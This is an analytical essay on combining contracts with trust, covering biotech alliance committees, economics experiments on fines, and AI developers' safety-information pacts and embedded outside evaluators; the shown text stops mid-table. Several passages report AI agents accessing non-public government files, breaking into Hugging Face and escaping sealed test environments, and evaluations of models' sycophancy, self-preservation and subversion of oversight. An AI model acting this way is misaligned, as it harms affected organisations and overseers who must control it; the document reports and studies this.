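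| Feature of the alliance | Odds of a committee multiplied by | Clearly different from no effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The partners will jointly own some inventions | 3.2 | Yes |
| One of two leading law firms advised | 3.2 | Yes |
| The work has several stages | 2.0 | Yes |
| The partners' tasks are integrated | 1.9 | Yes |
| The partners have an earlier deal | 1.6 | No |
| The partners are one unit better connected | 1.4 | Yes |
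| Stock market volatility is one unit higher | 0.9 | No |
| Only one side gave an exclusive licence | 0.7 | No |

On this reading, a one-unit rise in connectedness increases an average contract's chance of having a committee from 74.5% to about 80%. This positive effect still contradicts the view that well-connected companies rely on reputation instead of contracts, but it is much smaller than 32 points.

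The pattern fits Jennejohn's account of several hazards quite well. Joint ownership, his measure of spillover risk, has one of the strongest links with committees. Integrated tasks, which make coordination harder, are also linked with them. An exclusive licence from only one side, his measure of hold-up risk, shows no clear link, though Gilson and colleagues put that risk at the centre of their theory. Stock market volatility, his measure of uncertainty, shows no clear link either, but that result shouldn't count for much, because volatility has little to do with whether a chemist will find a compound.

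Committees were much more common when Cooley or WilmerHale had advised on the deal, which complicates both accounts. Companies with difficult projects may hire those firms, but the firms may also put a committee in most of the contracts they draft, whatever the hazards.

An earlier deal between the partners made little detectable difference to whether their contract set up a committee. The estimated odds were higher for repeat partners, but the estimate is imprecise enough to fit anything from slightly lower odds to three times the odds. If trust replaced legal duties, the odds should be lower. One interviewee said that previous deals wouldn't change how he drafted a contract. That would make sense if partners learn mostly about particular tasks, as in Chassang's model, because a new project would then return them to the fragile early stage. It would also make sense if lawyers start from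 the last contract.

Jennejohn also interviewed lawyers, managers and consultants, who gave the theory more support than the regression did. A law firm partner said the committees work because "nobody wants to escalate this to their boss", and another interviewee mentioned the embarrassment of having to go to the executives. This is almost exactly the mechanism that Gilson and colleagues had inferred from the wording of contracts. The law firm partner also called the steering committee an early warning system for when the science isn't working, which is the sort of bad news that collaborating companies are supposed to stop hiding. But another interviewee thought opportunism was a problem only in rare cases, with an eccentric founder at a small company. An alliance manager said the disputes that reached chief executives were typically about who owned the inventions.

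### Clauses that companies choose

None of this can show that committees make collaborations work better. Companies choose their clauses to suit their projects, and a harder project probably gets more of them. Imagine 100 easy projects and 100 hard ones, with numbers made up for the purpose. Easy projects succeed 60% of the time without a committee and hard ones 20% of the time, and a committee adds ten points to either. If 20 of the easy projects and 80 of the hard ones have committees, the results look like this:

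| | Easy projects that succeed | Hard projects that succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a committee | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 38 of 100 |
| Without a committee | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52 of 100 |

Committees help every project in this example, yet projects with committees do worse. A researcher who could measure difficulty would correct for it, but much of what makes a research project hard is visible only to the scientists involved. Jennejohn acknowledges that his data show patterns, not causes. He also has no measure of success. His model explains why a contract contains a committee but not what happened after the committee began meeting.

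The sample also has gaps. Most of the contracts involved publicly listed companies, which must publish agreements that are important to their business and often black out the commercial terms. Successful companies are therefore probably over-represented. Jennejohn cites the economists Josh Lerner and Ulrike Malmendier to argue that this bias changes the size of an estimated effect but not its direction. That gives some reassurance about the link between connections and committees. It helps less with understanding how a committee behaves in a failing alliance, because the companies most likely to fail are the least likely to be in the data.

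The data also leave out most informal dealings. The network records formal contracts between companies, but not which scientists are former colleagues or which executives play golf together. Two companies with no recorded ties may have trusted each other for years. A database of contracts doesn't show whether anyone read the quarterly reports, either. Interviews can fill in some of this, but executives may better remember the disputes they handled sensibly, and they can't easily tell whether a partner behaved well out of goodwill or because of the contract.

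### AI companies as sellers, and competitors as partners

There is a little evidence on what AI companies want from a flexible contract. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed decision-makers at AI firms about selling to the US Department of Defense and then interviewed some of them. His questions included whether they preferred creating solutions over following specifications, how much they cared about negotiating intellectual property rights, and whether they trusted the department to use AI ethically.

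Bowne concluded that the firms found the department an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. They wanted contracts that were collaborative, negotiated, quick to award and open to change during the work, and they were put off by fixed requirements. He recommended that the department use "other transactions" more, which are agreements exempt from many federal procurement rules.

This is evidence that AI companies see the same problem with specifications as Apple and SCI did. It is weak evidence about whether they would accept the rest of a braided contract. Their customer was the government, and a report to the Department of Defense doesn't help a rival build a better model. A seller may also like flexibility because it means fewer obligations, but a braided contract, while flexible about results, is strict about reporting. The thesis dates from February 2023, so the answers predate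 most of the growth in the companies that now train the most capable models.

IESE Business School's *Open Innovation* compares groups of companies that innovate together. Groups that included competitors faced more scrutiny from lawyers, but their members' aims were no more likely to clash. Clashes were most likely in groups where only some of the members had worked together before. IESE Business School doesn't claim that these associations are causal. The findings may also make working with competitors look easier than it is, because a group whose lawyers couldn't agree on what its members were allowed to tell each other would probably never have formed.

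## Laboratory experiments on written terms and trust

Companies choose their own contract clauses, but in a laboratory experiment the researcher assigns contracts at random, so a difference in behaviour probably comes from the terms. Economists have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with students who play for small sums.

Gilson and colleagues expect penalties on the promised result to do much more harm than penalties on the process, so it matters which kind of penalty each experiment used.

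### A wage, a request and a fine

Most of this research uses the gift-exchange game. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) uses a version in which one player, the employer, offers the other, the worker, a wage and asks for an effort level between 1 and 20. A worker who accepts then chooses his effort, and gets the wage whatever he chooses. Each unit of effort earns the employer 35 points and costs the worker 7, except the first, which costs the worker nothing.

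Suppose the employer offers 200 and asks for an effort of 15. If the worker complies, he spends 98 and keeps 102, and the employer makes 325. If he chooses 1, he keeps all 200 and the employer loses 165. A worker who cares only about money always chooses 1, and an employer who expects this offers almost nothing. In practice, many workers respond to higher wages with more effort, even when they will never meet the employer again.

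In the contract version, the employer can add a fine of up to 80 points, deducted from the wage if effort falls short of the request. In other sessions, the employer could offer a bonus for meeting the request instead. Twelve units of effort cost the worker 77 points and thirteen cost 84, so the largest fine can make a selfish worker supply 12 units but not 13. The players would jointly earn 343 points at 12 units and 567 at 20, so goodwill could still raise their earnings a lot. The fine is tied to the result because it depends on how much the worker delivers.

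The original experiment is in Fehr and Gaechter's *Do Incentive Contracts Crowd out Voluntary Cooperation?* Contracts with penalties crowded out so much goodwill that they were less efficient than contracts without any incentives, but employers still preferred the contracts with penalties.

Gächter, one of the two, later ran eight experiments on the same question with new colleagues, using 500 first-year students at the University of St. Gallen as participants. They describe two of the experiments as a conceptual replication of the earlier work. In five of the eight, players had a new, randomly chosen partner in every round. The table shows the average effort in those five.

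| What the strangers played | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties or bonuses at any stage | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Fines or bonuses in rounds 1–10 only | 6.3 | 1.8 | not played |
| Fines or bonuses in rounds 11–20 only | 5.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |

The original result held up only partly. Effort rose while the fines or bonuses were in force, so the contracts with penalties were not less productive here. But effort stayed far below 12, and hardly anyone did more than the contract made worthwhile. When the incentive was large enough to justify the requested effort, about three-quarters of workers supplied exactly that amount, and most of the rest supplied the minimum. Fines and bonuses produced about the same effort, although two earlier studies had found that bonuses worked better.

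Employers had a clear financial reason to prefer penalties. Among strangers without penalties, they kept only about 5% of the pair's earnings, compared with well over 40% when penalties were available.

Cooperation suffered most after the penalties ended. Players who had started with penalties then put in less than half the effort of players who had never had them. This is awkward for the theory, because braided contracts also rely on law at first and trust later. When players relied on trust for ten rounds before the penalties began, the later loss was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The comparison isn't exact, because a braided contract keeps its legal duties in force and those duties are of a different kind. Still, strangers who begin with enforceable outcomes seem less able to build trust than those who begin without them.

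The damage came mostly from the employers, who offered lower wages after the penalty rounds than employers who had never used penalties. Workers who still made an effort responded to a generous wage much as before. A possible reason is that employers can't tell who is fair when results are enforced. A fair worker and a selfish one both deliver exactly what the fine requires, so the employer has no reason to make a generous offer. Required reports are supposed to have the opposite effect, because they show each partner what the other does when nobody is forcing the result.

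The remaining three experiments kept the same two players together throughout, which is closer to two companies with a joint project. Effort averaged more than 12 in every phase, with or without penalties, and introducing penalties in the middle ten rounds made no clear difference. Afterwards effort was 12.6, about where it had started, while pairs that never had penalties had climbed to 16.9. The penalties didn't destroy existing cooperation, but pairs that had them missed the growth seen in the others. None of these experiments tested the case most like a braided contract, in which fixed pairs start with penalties.

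In the fixed pairs, about four in five accepted contracts with fines or bonuses included a request for more effort than the incentive could induce from a selfish worker. The written request seems to have worked as a statement of the employer's hopes, a little like an unenforceable memorandum of understanding.

### A court that catches some cheats

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) argue in *More Order with Less Law* that legal enforcement may do more harm when it works moderately well than when it works badly. In their game, one player decides whether to enter a contract without knowing whether the other will perform. If the other breaches, a court may or may not punish him.

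In this made-up example, you and a stranger each get 10 if you don't deal, and 40 if you deal and he performs. If he breaches, he gets 70 and you get nothing, unless the court establishes the breach. In that case, you get 40 and he gets nothing after damages and legal costs.

| Chance that the court punishes a breach | He earns on average by breaching (40 if he performs) | You earn on average if he breaches (10 if you stay out) |
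|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 4 |
| 30% | 49 | 12 |
| 80% | 14 | 32 |

When the chance of enforcement is 80%, even a selfish partner keeps the contract. At 10%, he would cheat, but you will deal with him only if you have some reason to think he is honest, so an honest reputation is worth having. At 30%, you do better to deal with anyone, because the court will compensate you often enough. But a selfish partner still gains by cheating, and honesty no longer brings him extra business.

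Bohnet and colleagues found support for this pattern in the laboratory. At intermediate levels of enforcement, more players breached their contracts and the pairs wasted money on trials. The penalty was again for failing to deliver what the contract promised.

The finding suggests that the risky duties in a braided contract are those an arbitrator might enforce one time in three. The promise by BMS and Pharmacopeia to use "all reasonable efforts", judged by three experts, could be one of them. A duty to send reports is fairly safe because a breach is easy to prove. Quiet shirking is less dangerous than it looks because nobody expects a court to detect it, so a partner will be on its guard.

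### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known experiment on fines took place outside the laboratory. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks, the researchers counted the late parents. Then six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for anyone more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not. Lateness rose significantly at the centres with the fine. When those centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, lateness did not fall back.

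Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents came to see the fine as a price, and also that a penalty can change what people know. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late every day, and the centre might have thrown their child out. Once it announced a fine of 10 shekels, they could infer that nothing much worse was likely.

On this explanation, a contract that caps the damages for misusing a partner's data may have a similar effect, because a company tempted to misuse the data knows the most it would have to pay. Low-powered enforcement requires narrow penalties, but small penalties can still do harm.

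The study covered only ten centres, and Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) acknowledge in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* that they had only weekly averages for each one. The blog Today in Econ (2007) pointed out that nobody had tested a large fine, so the result doesn't show that heavy penalties crowd out a sense of duty.

A French city later fined late parents in its municipal centres, and lateness did not go up. The city had involved parents in designing the scheme, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine grew with the delay and with the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. The scheme differed from Haifa's in too many ways to say which mattered, but the threat of exclusion fits the explanation about information, because French parents couldn't conclude that the fine was the worst that could happen.

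The Haifa fine is harder to classify than the penalties in the laboratory games. The parents had promised to arrive on time, so punctuality was in a sense the result. But lateness is also a procedural failing that is easy to prove, like sending a quarterly report a week late. Of all the penalties in these experiments, this is the closest to a penalty on process, and it backfired. An AI laboratory that owed a small fixed sum for each late report might decide that the delay was worth the money.

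Under the contract between BMS and Pharmacopeia, an uncorrected breach could lead to termination, with no set price for the breach. This is closer to the French city's threat than to the Haifa fine.

People may also respond to the size of a penalty more than to the insult of being threatened with one. Gilson and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Daniel Houser and colleagues as part of the evidence for crowding out. Houser's group concluded that threats of sanctions often failed because of the incentives they created, not the intentions behind them. If so, lawyers can't avoid the problem by wording a penalty politely.

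### Terms that left room for goodwill

There is less evidence that written terms help. The best support for braiding is still a 2004 experiment by Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger, in which enforcing the provable terms improved cooperation on the others. But the enforced terms were part of the exchange itself. Buyers and sellers could prove one aspect of what they traded and not another, and neither had a legal duty to keep the other informed. The experiment supports the general idea that a partial contract can strengthen an informal one, but it doesn't test the kind Gilson and colleagues describe.

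They also count Mary Rigdon's *Trust and reciprocity in incentive contracting* (2009) as evidence of complementarity. Rigdon found no evidence that relying on trust alone to motivate a worker was more efficient than using rewards or punishments. This counts against crowding out, but it doesn't show that formal terms make trust work better.

Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2005), in *Fairness and Contract Design*, built a game around the same distinction between what a partner can see and what a court can check. The employer could always see the worker's effort, but a court could verify it only if she paid for the means of verification. Even then, verification was imperfect and there was a limit on the fine. She could choose between three contracts:

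- An incentive contract, which fined the worker for unsatisfactory effort.
- A trust contract, which paid a generous wage up front.
- A bonus contract, in which she promised to pay extra for good work, although nobody could make her keep the promise.

The unenforceable bonus did best, provided that some of the players were fair-minded, while the generous upfront wage did worse than the fine. Informal enforcement therefore worked better than a court only when the employer could inspect the work before deciding what to pay. This is encouraging for the half of a braided contract that relies on trust, but it also suggests that partners should avoid large payments before they have seen any work.

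An earlier experiment by Fehr and other colleagues showed the same thing more directly. According to Gilson and colleagues, the proportion of workers who shirked fell from 65% to 21% when the game added a stage in which employers could respond to the effort they had seen.

Fehr and Klaus Schmidt reported in 2007 that adding a fine to the promised bonus could be less efficient than using the bonus alone. Their experiment comes close to testing what happens when partners use both formal and informal enforcement on the same promise, and the finding agrees with Gilson and colleagues' advice to keep courts away from the outcome.

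In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) provide more recent support for combining trust with enforcement. They varied how much employers trusted workers and how many ways employers had to enforce the deal. More trust brought large gains when employers had better means of enforcement, but no improvement when enforcement was difficult.

Bartling and colleagues explain this by equilibrium selection, in which the same rules can support more than one stable pattern of behaviour and people's expectations determine which one they settle into. If the rules make cheating the only sensible choice, people who trust are soon let down. If the rules allow cooperation to last, a pair that starts out trusting can keep cooperating, while a suspicious pair remains uncooperative.

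This result supports braiding because it suggests that legal terms and trust can each be worth more when the other is present. It gives less support to the claim that the contract creates the trust, since here the experimenters supplied it. Two suspicious companies with an excellent contract might still settle into the bad pattern.

### Players who could see everything

None of these experiments punished anyone for withholding information, refusing a visit or blocking a joint decision, so none directly tests the prediction about process duties. The Haifa fine comes closest to testing it.

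The games also remove the problem that the process duties are meant to solve. In the St. Gallen experiments, the computer told both players every choice, so an employer who got an effort of 3 knew it, and a duty to report would have added nothing. A drug company whose partner reports after a year that it has found nothing cannot tell from that result how hard the partner worked.

Other experiments, such as those supporting generous tit for tat, include misleading signals but no contract. Researchers have mostly studied noise and contracts separately, while the argument for braiding concerns both at once.

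Combining them would not be difficult. In the gift-exchange game, effort could merely raise the chance of success, and the employer could see only whether the worker succeeded. Experimenters could randomly assign pairs to play with no penalty, a fine for every failure, or a fine for refusing to show a record of the effort. The theory predicts that employers in the last group would keep offering good wages after an unlucky failure, and would continue even if the fine were later removed, the point at which players in the St. Gallen experiment stopped cooperating. If wages fell just as far in that group, the distinction between low-powered and high-powered enforcement would be in doubt.

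### From students to companies

The St. Gallen students earned about 45 Swiss francs each for two hours. They never learned who their partner was, each decided alone, and the money they lost was their own. Very little of this applies to an employee on a steering committee.

In a company, a lawyer negotiates the penalty, shareholders pay it and a chemist does the work. The chemist may never read the clause, so it may not offend her. The loss of goodwill that psychologists worry about may therefore be weaker between companies than between students in a laboratory.

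But the people who do read the clause are lawyers and finance staff, whose job includes working out what a breach would cost. They already see a penalty as a price, without the prompt of a day-care fine. Effects that depend on calculation, such as cheating when a court catches only some cheats, will probably carry over to them better than effects that depend on hurt feelings.

The games also leave out employees' own incentives. Each player keeps what he earns, whereas an employee with an annual bonus may be tempted to cheat a partner at her employer's expense. And as Lilly's secret team showed, fair-minded people on a joint project can't guarantee that their colleagues elsewhere in the company will act fairly.

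Escalation may weaken individual goodwill too. In a 2000 experiment on pay and effort, Gary Charness found that passing responsibility for an outcome to an outside authority reduced people's impulse to be honest, loyal or generous. A committee member who knows her superiors will settle any dispute might feel less responsible for treating the other side fairly. But she has to explain herself to her boss, so she can't shed that responsibility as easily as Charness's subjects could.

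The experiments roughly suggest that half of people reciprocate. If companies drew committee members at random, a three-person team would consist entirely of reciprocators only one time in eight. But companies don't choose at random, and a firm that wants a collaboration to work can send people with a record of dealing fairly with outsiders and pay them for the long-term result instead of this year's.

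A company may also have a reason to cooperate that students lack when they know the game ends after thirty rounds. The economist David Kreps described the firm as a long-lived holder of reputation, which can make keeping its word worthwhile beyond any one employee's career. This suggests that these experiments understate how well companies can cooperate, but only for companies whose managers expect to still be there, or to be held accountable, when the benefits of that reputation arrive.

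## What AI developers have agreed to share

Frontier developers have been signing agreements and making public promises about safety information since 2025, which provides some evidence of what competing AI companies will accept. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and several of the arrangements began only in late 2026.

### Warnings between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies launched in July 2023 to cooperate on safety and security. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the members had signed an agreement to share information after their experts and lawyers spent a year working out what it should cover.

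The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the March 2025 agreement covers. Members can tell each other about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and about threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a company's systems. They can also warn each other about "capabilities of concern", for instance if a model could attack computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon.

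Warnings about capabilities are the hardest to share, because a company would have to tell its competitors what its own model can do, perhaps before releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had successfully shared the information the agreement covers. The examples it gave were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, all of which a company can share without revealing much about an unreleased model.

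The sharing also seems to be optional. The Forum called it voluntary when announcing the agreement, whose text it hasn't published. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* couldn't tell how the agreement would be enforced, if at all. The companies' lawyers probably insisted that the agreement require members to keep each other's information confidential. If so, a court could punish a member for leaking a rival's warning, but not for failing to send one.

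The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange methods for detecting when Chinese companies train cheaper models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. The post is a weak source, but the report is plausible because all three companies benefit when any of them catches an outsider doing this. The report is little evidence of whether they would share information that one of the others could use against them.

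### What a deadline would have changed

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents (models that operate computers on their own) opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Other incidents came to light in the same months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website as one of several incidents that became public after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says show a loss of control.

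Australia heard about it between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August that was. The table shows how long Australia could have waited under two hypothetical rules, if OpenAI had no duty to look and found out as late as 31 August.

| Rule | When Australia hears, at the latest |
|---|---|
| No deadline, as happened | 10 September |
| Notice within 72 hours of discovery | 3 September |
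| Review of each month's agent records by the end of the next month, then notice within 72 hours | 3 August |

A deadline that runs from discovery saves at least a week here, but it doesn't address the weeks between June and August. It may even give a company a reason not to look, since the deadline doesn't start running until somebody finds something. The duty to review records deals with that, if the reviewers would have spotted the problem.

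A deadline also makes a breach easy to prove, as with the quarterly reports that BMS and Pharmacopeia owed each other. Without a deadline, the other side would have to show that a delay of, say, three weeks was unreasonably long, and OpenAI could answer that it was still investigating. A duty to report "promptly" would only partly solve this problem.

Under a pact between developers, the same notice would also go to competitors, whose agents may be behaving similarly. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into outside organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. A developer that heard early about another company's agent could search its own records for the same behaviour.

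A company that must report within three days will sometimes be wrong about what happened, which is a good reason to treat the first notice as provisional and require a fuller account later.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes its own information-sharing work from incident reporting, which one of its presentations describes as something companies typically owe to an authority within a defined time after an incident. Information sharing is looser, and the Forum wrote in a May brief that sharing between a developer and a government may be informal and depend on what both find useful (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The brief also called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

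### Two companies test each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to run its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They ran the tests in simulated settings, with some of the models' usual external safeguards switched off, and both published their results on 27 August.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe how Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, try to preserve themselves or help people misuse them, and whether they could undermine safety tests and oversight. They found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. All the models from both companies except o3 were sycophantic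 to some degree.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted. On questions designed to provoke made-up answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but made more mistakes. According to VentureBeat, the results differed more between kinds of model than between companies, and both companies' reasoning models resisted jailbreaks fairly well.

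Anthropic learned that o3 was less sycophantic than its own models, and OpenAI learned that Claude gave wrong answers less often than its models did. But the companies tested only publicly available models, so an outsider with a paid account could have discovered much of this. Their main advantage over an outsider was that they relaxed safeguards for each other. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said was substantially better on sycophancy and hallucination.

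Each company learned that the other would accept public criticism. Because they published on the same day, neither could make its own report harsher after reading the other's published one. Gilson and colleagues recommend this kind of modest start, but it was a single round, and neither company was obliged to do another.

### Letting outside evaluators in

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

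Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority held by METR, the non-profit Amodei gave as an example. Gyges is right about this, because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, but a company can drop a promise it made to nobody in particular and face only criticism. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

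Anthropic's terms were fairly generous. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR's team had started work and would publish its assessments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Pharmacopeia similarly excluded its screening technology from what it shared with BMS, and BMS still learned a lot.

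Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training runs, mainly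 for OpenAI's researchers. METR will assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

The four evaluators' terms are unusually well documented, because OpenAI let some of them publish the conditions of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the following arrangement:

- Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
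- OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A disagreement goes to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings.

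This escalation procedure looks a lot like the contract referee in the deal between BMS and Pharmacopeia, but Pharmacopeia had half the votes on the steering committee, while Transluce has none. Everyone Transluce can appeal to is on OpenAI's side, although OpenAI describes the board committee as independent. Transluce does have the right to complain publicly.

Apollo says it can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed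 by UA.News in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

That last promise would be very difficult to enforce. OpenAI will nearly always have some intellectual property reason for withholding a training record, and Apollo can't judge that reason without seeing the record. The same problem arose with the duty of BMS's executives to try in good faith to resolve a deadlock. Apollo's remedy is the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This informal enforcement depends on OpenAI caring about how a refusal looks.

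Critics think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

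The restriction on employees matters because the person most likely to know about a problem outside the agreed scope is one whom nobody thought to put on the list. Emisphere's chief executive spoke to people at Lilly every day and never heard about Lilly's secret team. Evaluators who mostly meet people chosen by OpenAI could easily be in the same position.

Companies also gain influence by choosing their evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators that have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5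 billion, and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI has the help.

None of these agreements gives one developer anything from another. But METR will be examining models at both companies, so it can notice when one doesn't do something the other does routinely. It presumably can't pass on the details, because both companies will want their information kept confidential. Each developer could still learn independently checked information about its rival from METR's public reports.

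### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to assign an internal team to make sure this monitoring works. It also promised to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator and to set up an independent board committee to oversee all this.

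Like the duties in a braided contract, these promises govern process and leave open how safe a model has to be. But each company's promises cover only its own conduct. No signatory has to tell another what its monitoring found, and none of the four promises has a deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single way of testing. The only joint promise is to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, with no stated consequence for a company that stops attending.

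Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord as legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the FTC could still punish a company for breaking a public promise. That would protect customers who relied on the promise, but it would not give other signatories a legal claim.

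The accord's signatories also differ from the Forum's members. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but didn't sign the accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed it but weren't on the Forum's list of members in June. So even if both arrangements worked well, some of the companies that promised outside audits would have no agreed channel for telling the others what the auditors found.

A developer that has made several loose promises can more easily keep only the weakest. When OpenAI announced its evaluators, it linked them to the accord, which asks only for an independent evaluator, and not to Altman's pledge of employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks this suggests OpenAI is retreating from the stronger commitment, and hopes he is wrong. If the pledge had been a clause in a contract, the other party could have cited it.

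The accord's text is public, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government met leading AI companies in August about rules for frontier models and kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers. The newest joint pledge is the Dumfries House Principles, from December. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to these ten principles for responsible development, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. Broad principles like these are easy to sign because a company can seldom be shown to have broken one.

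### Microsoft, OpenAI and a claim nobody could check

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI made large sums of money depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was very hard to prove. Microsoft invested in return for a share of OpenAI's revenue and a licence to its technology, but the licence excluded AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its own board would decide when it had built one. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to announce AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the announcement.

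In October 2025 the companies gave the decision to an independent panel of experts, which would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The revenue payments would continue until the panel verified such a claim. The panel resembles the three expert arbitrators in the agreement between BMS and Pharmacopeia, except that it would rule on a result. Whether a system "outperforms" people at "most" kinds of work is open to argument, and billions of dollars would have depended on the answer.

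OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, though no longer exclusively. A claim to have reached AGI therefore now matters much less between them. Once a lot of money depended on that judgement, they replaced it with fixed dates. Developers considering a pact that takes effect when a model becomes "dangerous" might end up doing the same.

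### How much of this is braiding

The table compares the five arrangements that involve sharing information or admitting outsiders. For arrangements whose text is private, the entries on enforcement are inferences.

| | Forum agreement | 2025 joint tests | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its evaluators | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
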